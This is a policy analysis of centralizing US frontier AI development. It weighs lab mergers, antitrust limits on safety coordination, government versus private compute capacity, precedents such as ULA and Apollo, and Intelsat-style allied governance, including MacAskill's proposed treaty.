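The exchange could even leave the United States worse off. If export controls held the growth of China's compute to threefold a year, pooling three projects would save China 12 months, more than the United States would save, because China's compute would be growing more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar add that China might centralize more efficiently, try harder to steal model weights, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But China may lack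 the chips to compete, in which case a merger would increase the American lead.

A lead also has to be used well. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization might make a pause less likely at the crucial time, even with a longer lead, because a pause would be hard to justify in a project meant to beat China. The argument for pooling depends on a government being willing to accelerate now and stop later, but it includes no way to hold the government to stopping.

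### Designs between one project and many

Davidson has suggested centralizing only the most expensive part of the work. One project would do all the pre-training and test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, build products and compete for customers. The training project could not sell to the public, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices. It would have no Western rival to race, while the public would still benefit from competition.

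The design depends on pre-training remaining the most important step. AI companies are using more compute for the later stages of training, where models learn to reason and act by themselves. If dangerous abilities come from those stages, the product companies could race each other to develop them. The training project would also have access to each new model first and could use it for its own research. Davidson acknowledges that someone still has to show that limits on such a project would hold.

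Another proposal in the Forethought analysis would keep the companies separate but limit how far ahead any of them could get. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective compute" as its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. At fivefold annual growth from chips alone, a tenfold gap is about 17 months of progress, and better methods would shorten that. The rule would reduce the leader's market power, but it would also put powerful weights in more places where spies could steal them.

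OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Even in 2018 the promise was weak, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. The clause was still on the company's website in June 2026, but it no longer seems to guide policy. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped the promise from its new statement of principles. OpenAI now says that cooperation with governments and other AGI efforts may be necessary at times, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026).

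OpenAI now wants companies to keep competing under common safety standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The company proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity leaves less room for dispute than "AGI," but companies would need to test on the same text, and a model can improve at prediction without becoming proportionally more dangerous.

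Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. So companies can slow down a little without merging, but these pauses are short and each company chose its own terms.

### What happened when Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses

The United States has already merged two rivals that built a technology it considered vital to national security. In the 1990s the Air Force helped Boeing and Lockheed Martin develop new rockets, the Delta IV and the Atlas V, expecting commercial satellite companies to cover much of the cost. Commercial demand fell short, both companies lost money, and the Pentagon feared that one would quit and leave it with a single type of rocket.

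Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which they would own equally. They predicted it would save the government $100 million to $150 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, thought the venture would harm competition. It allowed the deal in 2006, with conditions, because the Pentagon said the national security benefits outweighed that harm. SpaceX sued to stop the merger, but a judge dismissed the case because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket ready to compete.

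ULA was very reliable. It flew more than 150 missions without destroying a payload, although one early launch left its satellites in too low an orbit. SpaceX, by contrast, lost a cargo mission in 2015 and a customer's satellite in a launchpad explosion in 2016. ULA also kept both rockets in service, so the merger left the Pentagon with one supplier but still two types of rocket.

The launch program's costs, however, rose so much that in 2012 the Pentagon had to justify its continuation to Congress. The merger was only partly to blame, since the end of the space shuttle had also left engine makers with fewer orders. But the government had no other supplier to turn to. When SpaceX won its first GPS satellite launch in 2016, it charged $82.7 million, which the Air Force said was roughly 40 percent less than it had been paying. By the end of that year, ULA had cut the price of its basic Atlas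 V by about a third.

Competition also changed the technology. SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. ULA announced a new rocket, Vulcan, in 2015, once SpaceX was a serious threat and Congress was restricting the Russian engines that the Atlas V used. Vulcan first flew in January 2024. In April 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX 28 of 54 planned launches, ULA 19 and Blue Origin 7.

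This history supports the advocates of competition on price and innovation, and the advocates of a merger on reliability. It also shows that competition depends on whether newcomers can enter the market. SpaceX survived its early years on private money and NASA contracts to carry cargo to the space station, then sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to bid on military launches. It won certification in May 2015, more than eight years after the merger. An AI project that held most of the country's advanced chips would leave a newcomer with far fewer resources than SpaceX had. And if AGI is only a few years away, the country could not wait eight years for a competitor to correct the project's mistakes.

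Fusion energy is a more disputed example. In the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's article, one reader argued that American funding had favored tokamaks, doughnut-shaped magnetic reactors, for decades at the expense of possibly better designs. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics. Nobody can know whether more varied funding would have worked better, but the first reader's worry applies to an AI project too. A committee that controlled all the large training runs could back the wrong method for years without a rival to expose the error.

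### What rivals may agree on

Separate companies can slow down together only if they coordinate, and antitrust law restricts how they do it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits, but weigh the harms and benefits of most others.

Competing companies can share technical warnings with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue.

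An agreement to slow training is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The government brought a similar case in 1969, accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies would have to argue something close to that.

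The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must weigh the research's benefits, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Rivals could use the Act to run a shared safety laboratory, but it generally doesn't cover promises to hold back other research, which are the core of a slowdown.

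In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Lehane was probably right that those talks didn't need one, but Amodei wanted to slow the industry down, which does carry legal risk.

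Congress has considered both kinds of protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their technology, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Representative Bob Latta's amendment to the defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also exempt companies that exchange information to coordinate delays meant to reduce security risks.

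*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill in late November. Companies therefore could not yet rely on the exemption. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would require companies, in exchange for such protection, to regularly publish the weights of capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. That would answer part of Ferguson's objection, since newcomers could build on the published models.

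The Defense Production Act already offers another route, since it lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used this provision in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Congress wrote the provision mainly to help companies prepare for emergencies and increase supply, so it fits a plan to pool chips better than a plan to leave them idle.

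A merger would make it legally easier for AI companies to pause training, an advantage that has little to do with compute. Under antitrust law, three companies that agree to stop training for six months risk a lawsuit, but if the government lets them merge, the new company can stop whenever its managers decide to.

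## Whether a government project could match private companies in money, compute and speed

After a merger, an American AI project would have to keep growing as fast as the separate companies had. The United States could afford this, but it is much less clear that a government project could spend the money as quickly or as well as private companies do.

### Manhattan and Apollo at today's scale

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so the same share would be about $128 billion. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 0.8 percent for Apollo, or about $256 billion today, but that figure covers all of NASA's spending in its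 peak year.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. As a share of the economy, even the earlier figure is more than five times the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society calculates that the whole US effort to reach the Moon, including Project Gemini, took a share of the economy equal to $717 billion in 2020. The same share of today's economy is about $1.1 trillion, which the four companies would spend in roughly a year and a half.

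Most of this money does not go into training new models. It also pays for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services and the chips used to run AI models for customers, and some of it is spent abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and part of that served their customers. Google and Meta also train models, so the total for training is hard to estimate. If three quarters of the $725 billion pays for AI, and a quarter of the resulting capacity is used to develop new models, the companies would be spending about $136 billion a year on development, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. A government that repeated the Manhattan Project's effort might therefore match what these companies spend on developing models, but it would fall far short of their total spending.

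### Appropriations and private capital

The federal government can borrow far more than any company. Its deficit in fiscal year 2025 was about $1.8 trillion, and borrowing another $128 billion would have increased that by 7 percent. The government can also keep funding a project that earns nothing. Early planners expected the atomic bomb to cost about $148 million, and it cost $2.2 billion. A company whose costs had grown fifteenfold, with no product to sell, would probably have lost its investors.

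But Congress generally has to renew the money every year, and federal law mostly forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. OpenAI could sign a 20-year lease in Ohio because it expected future revenue, whereas the Energy Department has spent the autumn on a temporary budget, waiting to learn what the Genesis Mission will get. FedScoop quotes Gil calling Congress "an indispensable partner" in what he describes as a decade-long effort, so he will probably need Congress to renew the funding many times.

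Apollo shows that Congress can do better. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits Apollo's success partly to large sums early on, when engineers faced the hardest problems. Few NASA programs since then have had such early funding, and most have missed their original schedules. Federal energy research is a less encouraging precedent. Its funding rose quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s and peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. Congress also funded the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large projects that industry considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

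The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the difference to who would use the technology. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, while new energy technology had to sell in a market. AI is closer to energy in this respect. If good commercial models were cheap and plentiful, members of Congress would ask every year why taxpayers should pay for another one.

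Private investors expect a return and can stop lending within weeks if revenue disappoints. The companies would then have to cancel data centers, even if China were not slowing down. For now, though, even the government is seeking money from private investors. In July 2026, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, asked industry how to build a national center with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026), the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. That is about thirteen times the yearly maximum that the Senate draft would allow for Genesis work.

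### Public and private machines

The Energy Department's largest supercomputer, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 29.7 megawatts, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, uses 24.6, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest scientific computers. The largest private site is Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). TOP500 records what a machine uses during a test, while Epoch AI estimates what a site could use and expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. These caveats matter little to the comparison because the New Carlisle figure is about 35 times El Capitan's.

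Counting chips is harder because a new chip does the work of several old ones, so the table uses H100 equivalents. El Capitan's figure is rough. It is based on early 2025, when El Capitan had 22 percent of the computing power of Colossus 1, the largest private site at the time. The figures for the private sites come from Epoch AI projections for dates between June and November 2026.

| Site | Owner and main user | Power | H100 equivalents |
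|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Energy Department | 30 MW | about 44,000 |
| Solstice (planned) | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | not announced | about 250,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 820,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.0 million |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1.1 million |

Livermore bought El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which takes very precise arithmetic, while AI training works well with less precision. The government has no larger computer with which to compete with AI companies. According to Epoch AI, private owners' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, because private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold.

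Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, would narrow the gap if it existed today. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave 2026 as the date for a smaller companion, Equinox. *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing center (ALCF), still describes both as "in early stages of development." Solstice would have been close to a world record in the spring of 2025. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a public machine finished two years late would compete with machines about ten times as large as those its planners had in mind.

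### How large a training run a national project could reach

In July 2025, Berg and Ho concluded that a government project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4. They assumed that the government started the project, brought private chips under one organization, and spent as large a share of GDP as NASA did at its peak.

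One of their calculations starts with the money:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The government spends $244 billion a year for three years (0.8 percent of GDP in 2025), 80 percent of it on hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30 percent more each year after that. The chips then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and do useful work 40 percent of the time. The final factor of 2 accounts for chips working twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit ones.

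Berg and Ho's other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. By the end of 2027 these buyers would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The two answers are close because the companies were already on course to spend roughly what the government would, so the estimate depends less on new public money than it first appears. If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of what the companies spend, it would bid against them for the same chips, and Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out the effect on prices.

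Electricity looks harder to supply than Berg and Ho thought. They estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. At Colossus 2's present ratio of power to computing, the same computing would need about 23 gigawatts. More efficient chips will help, and the planned Stargate site in New Mexico implies about 9 gigawatts. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from their assumption about how busy the chips would be. They also thought $8 billion might pay for the generating plant, but SB Energy expects to spend $33 billion on one for its campus in Ohio. An Apollo-sized budget could cover that, but such a plant would take longer to build.

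Private growth since July 2025 has shifted the comparison in the companies' favor. The $244 billion used to represent an all-out national effort is now about a third of what four companies plan to spend in a year. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 27 million Berg and Ho estimated for a national project. A single data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, may reach 3.5 million in November 2027.

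The government also never started the three years of spending. A project that began in December 2026 could not buy 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, so it would have to take over chips that other people own. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, a few of them abroad, have 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in total, which is between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents, depending on how old the chips are. Using them all for one training run would mean shutting down the AI services that hospitals, banks and the Pentagon now use.

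A less drastic version would leave those services alone and pool only the compute the companies already set aside for development. Berg and Ho think this would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and bring its progress forward by about a year. That is a little more than the gain from merging three equal companies.

Even a project with enough chips could not jump straight to a run 500 times larger. Engineers have to test a method at small scale, find what breaks and try again at a larger scale, and some of these steps have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A war over Taiwan would also give the government its best reason to start the project while cutting off most of its chips.

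### Procurement, pay and clearances

The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing suggests that a government project could struggle to move quickly. The Pentagon asked for bids on a contract called JEDI in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, then split a replacement among four companies in December 2022. The process took nearly four and a half years, longer than the Manhattan Project took to produce a bomb after the Army set up an office for it.

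Officials can move faster when Congress and their superiors let them. Operation Warp Speed signed its contract with Pfizer about two months after it began, using an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. The Energy Department has also found a quicker way to get computers. It ordered El Capitan in 2019 and had it running in 2024. Lux, an AI machine at Oak Ridge with about 4,000 GPUs, opened in November 2026, a little over a year after the department and the chipmaker AMD agreed to build it (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). AMD paid part of the cost and gets about half of the machine's time in return (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, 2026). Lux was built quickly partly because it is small. The department announced two larger systems for Los Alamos in October 2025, and they should be fully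 deployed in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2026).

Staffing is a bigger problem than hardware. Federal agencies took an average of about 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, against a target of 80. The main civil service pay scale stops at about $197,000 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged around $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years that same year. Few people earn that much, but a project trying to train the world's best model would want to hire some of them.

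Contractors can pay more than agencies can, which is one reason the national laboratories use them. But the government also limits how much of that pay it will cover. Under contracts that reimburse costs, the limit was $646,000 per employee in 2024. A company could add its own money or insist on a fixed price, though a fixed price is hard to set for research that nobody has done before. Patriotism or curiosity might make up some of the difference in pay, as they did at Los Alamos, but Los Alamos didn't have to compete with employers who offered shares.

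NASA's recent experience with staffing isn't encouraging. About one in five employees left in 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, and the agency is now recruiting engineers from industry on two-year terms. Two years is long enough to contribute to a training run, but rather short for someone who must first wait for a security clearance. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. Anthropic's clearance as a company took 18 months. Clearances are also normally open only to citizens. According to the research group MacroPolo, more of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. A project could let foreign researchers do unclassified work, but that might exclude them from the most advanced models.

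### Construction, and what only a government can do

No recent federal project has come close to the speed of private builders. xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, in 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. Berg and Ho note that the industry considers 16 months very impressive for a similar project. By September 2026, Musk claimed that 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2, and he says SpaceX can build 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027.

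Much of this speed comes from starting before the electricity is ready. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* describes 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 that could produce about 2.5 gigawatts. SpaceX is allowed to run only half of them permanently, but Mississippi is letting it use the others until July 2027. Other companies have chips but nowhere to use them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said his problem is chips sitting in inventory that he can't plug in.

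A government project would be strongest at building the physical infrastructure. The president can put its orders for chips, turbines and transformers ahead of everyone else's, as the AAA priority rating did for the Manhattan Project. He can also offer federal land and exempt a federal site from many air pollution rules for a year at a time. Officials can promise to buy a turbine factory's output for a decade, which would persuade a manufacturer to expand even if it doubted that private orders would last. The federal government also used to build quickly. The first full-scale plutonium reactor, at Hanford, started up about a year after work on it began in 1943.

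Berg and Ho go further and suggest that a project could requisition electricity from existing plants near its data centers. They calculate that bringing the sites at Abilene and at Homer City, Pennsylvania, up to 7.4 gigawatts would take around 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity and 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. But the Defense Production Act no longer includes a requisition power, so officials would have to stretch its power to allocate materials and services. People would also notice a rise in their electricity bills.

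A priority order also takes chips away from other buyers. It could put a national project first in line for next year's chips, but it would not increase the supply for at least a year, and the companies that lost their place would include those whose models the Pentagon uses. The country would gain only if the project used the chips better than those companies would have.

### Taking over the buildings

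A government project that pooled the companies' chips would not need to spend 122 days on a data center or five years on a supercomputer, because private firms have already built them. It would be the largest AI project in the world on the day it took control, so critics can easily overstate the problem of a slow start. The companies have no comparable way to expand while they remain separate.

The companies' experience suggests that chips are easier to acquire than the skill to use them well. SpaceX probably builds data centers faster than anyone. Yet Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 and as one of three users of Colossus 2, so SpaceX is renting capacity to a competitor that had more use for it. Training a model well depends on many small decisions, such as which data to throw out, which experiment to stop, whom to promote, and when to restart a run that has gone wrong.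 A team that makes these decisions badly can waste ten times the compute. When there are several companies, customers and investors eventually find out which managers decide well, but a single project has to choose its managers in advance.

Groves partly avoided this problem by hiring whole organizations such as DuPont, whose engineers and managers had already built chemical plants together. An AI project could do the same by contracting Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to run its own part of the pooled compute, with its own staff and pay. That would preserve most of what makes the companies productive, but the project would then have several management teams with different methods, each wanting more of the chips for its own model.

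## Intelsat as a rulebook for an allied AI project

When a project hires several companies, someone has to choose between them and divide the chips. In an allied project, several governments would share those decisions, though most would have paid for only a small part of the equipment. The United States and its allies dealt with a similar problem in 1964, when they founded Intelsat to build a satellite network that only the Americans could launch. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, recommends early Intelsat as a model for AI alongside the more familiar Manhattan Project and CERN.

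### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They proposed a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States was ahead.

The telephone company AT&T already planned a network of medium-altitude satellites. These would have moved across the sky, so the network would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations. Most of the traffic was between the United States and Europe, which gave AT&T little reason to serve poorer countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries before they turned to communism, and it preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. Three of these can cover nearly everything except the polar regions, as *Interim Arrangements for a Global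 Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) explains.

The Pentagon wanted private ownership because it thought that would be faster, while the State Department wanted public ownership. In 1962 Congress settled on a private company with a public task, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. Telecommunications carriers took half the shares and the public took the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Congress told COMSAT to build a global system with other countries, although the government had not consulted any of them and had barely considered how this would work.

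### A manager, a committee and a shared bill

The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (British printing, 1966), made the members joint owners of the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Each country arranged its own ground stations. Governments could join directly or send a telecommunications body in their place. The United States sent COMSAT, which cast the American votes and managed the whole system.

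Each member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs and its votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American quota. Of the initial $200 million budget, COMSAT owed $122 million under its 61 percent quota, the United Kingdom owed $16.8 million, and Vatican City owed $100,000. Users paid for satellite time, and members earned a return on their capital.

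A committee of the members set policy, and COMSAT carried it out. COMSAT drew up the budgets and ran the bidding for contracts, but needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Although COMSAT held a majority of the votes, it also needed votes from other members to approve its own management fee.

The treaty required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price. COMSAT could spread contracts among the member states in line with their quotas only when bids were comparable in price, quality and delivery. This preference was much weaker than the European Space Agency's. American manufacturers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace supplied satellites to Intelsat from the late 1960s through the 1980s, according to Pelton (2025).

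European members got access to the technology they had helped pay for. Contractors generally had to disclose inventions and technical data from Intelsat work, and any member could use them without paying royalties, though only for the Intelsat system. The treaty excluded information about rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

This bargain would be harder to copy for AI. A country that misused a satellite design still needed a rocket to launch its own satellite, and in the 1960s only a superpower could supply a suitable one, whereas a country with a copy of the model weights needs only enough chips to run them. An allied project could share its results more safely by running the model itself and giving members access, but members would then depend on whoever controls the data center.

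### How the votes worked in 1964

The committee tried to act unanimously, and mostly did. When it couldn't, ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including the choice of satellite, the main budget categories and large contracts. The members in favor had to hold at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's quota. The United States held 61 of the 100 points, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. The other members held 39 points between them, so they couldn't pass anything without the United States, but the United States needed about a third of their votes to pass these decisions.

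Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points together. The United States had insisted on including them as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. Even with all three on its side, the United States needed at least 4 points from Europe to reach the required 12.5 beyond its own quota, and France's 6.1 would have been enough. The United States could also reach 12.5 without the three, since Britain and France together had 14.5. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days on the type of satellite, a budget category, a contract or a launch, the required margin dropped to 8.5, and the United States could go ahead with its three non-European partners. This exception covered only the early program, up to basic global coverage. The committee could also meet with 8.5 points present beyond the American quota, so a complete European boycott would not have stopped it.

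New members reduced everyone's quota proportionally, but the treaty limited the newcomers to 17 percent in total. Hadshar and MacAskill say that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent, and give its starting share as 60.1 percent. Those figures don't fit together:

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

The treaty's annex and the 1965 article both give 61.0, so 60.1 is probably a slip. The difference matters because at 49.9 percent the United States would have lost its automatic majority. The treaty doesn't state a minimum US share. That minimum follows from the limit on newcomers. It also assumes that the United States kept paying its share, since a member that declined to help with cost overruns would lose part of its quota to those that paid.

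The same dilution would have weakened the three non-European partners. If the newcomers had reached their limit, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 points combined, and the United States would have needed another 1.4 points from other members to use the 8.5-point exception.

### Temporary terms, then permanent ones

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realized they lacked the technology. They accepted an American majority in return for a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position later. American negotiators tried to make the temporary arrangement last as long as possible.

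The 1964 treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The new terms were supposed to take effect by January 1970 but did not do so until February 1973. The old terms stayed in force until then, so delay favored the United States.

The United States could also have blocked the new treaty, which needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The American quota could hardly fall below half, so the other members could not reach the quota threshold alone. The United States approved the treaty anyway. By then it had won the early decisions it cared about most, especially the choice of satellite, so its majority mattered less.

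The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), barred any member of the governing board from casting more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the system. The other governors split any excess equally. If the United States had accounted for half of the use on a board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would have gained about half a percentage point, a large increase for those with the smallest shares. The limit applied only to votes, so the United States might still have had to provide half of the capital.

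Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second. COMSAT had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

Intelsat did what its founders wanted. Its first satellite flew in April 1965, and the network covered every continent in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. For more than a decade it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications, and the Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, stayed small. This is good evidence that allies can build an important technology together while one of them dominates, but it is a single case, and the competitor was unusually weak. The Soviet Union was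 behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic.

Regional satellites and undersea fiber-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. In 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition would serve the national interest, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. New satellite companies complained that Intelsat's ties to governments gave it an unfair advantage, and Intelsat's own leaders wanted to make business decisions faster. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001 under a holding company in Bermuda (Via Satellite, *SSPI Timeline*, 2010).

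The governments kept a small treaty organization, ITSO, to oversee Intelsat's public service obligations. The company was supposed to fund ITSO, but the agreement left the amount open to negotiation. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), the organization's head complained that the company had chosen an arbitrary sum, far below ITSO's entitlement under the agreement, which left ITSO "hamstrung." If an AI project later sold its models to a private firm, and the firm paid for its own oversight, that oversight could be underfunded in the same way.

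### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The 2025 report left membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work. In January 2026 Forethought published a design by MacAskill that fills in many of these details and includes a plain-English draft treaty. He expects to be wrong about the specifics but thinks a concrete proposal is easier to criticize.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will take part. Taiwan and China could both join later.

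| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15 percent in total | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 percent, sold in stages | Countries only |

Countries in good standing are those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack the members. They would split half of their equity equally and half by population. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent and share in the profits, but they would have no vote.

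These shares would be fixed, whereas Intelsat's changed with use. If the other founders used the models twice as much as expected, they would gain no votes without renegotiating the treaty. The eight would average less than 2 percent each, and MacAskill gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight divided their 15 percent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent and no seat. The 1964 treaty let small members combine their quotas to send one representative, and an AI treaty would need something similar.

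A later buyer could also get more votes than the eight smaller founders together by buying all 23 percent. The draft doesn't limit how much one country may buy, and China is among those invited. The members could refuse to admit such a buyer, but that would be a major decision, which requires a larger majority.

Like Intelsat, the project would contract out the technical work, hiring one or more companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and would itself own the resulting models. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States. The project would also use kill switches and split the model weights to discourage any member from taking over.

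Members would also agree to restrict frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty lets them train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approves and can check that the model won't gain the ability to automate much of AI research. By Berg and Ho's figures, that limit is about 50 times GPT-4's training run, but only two and a half times the largest run known in July 2025. The leading companies may already have passed it. The project could change the limit as technology improved.

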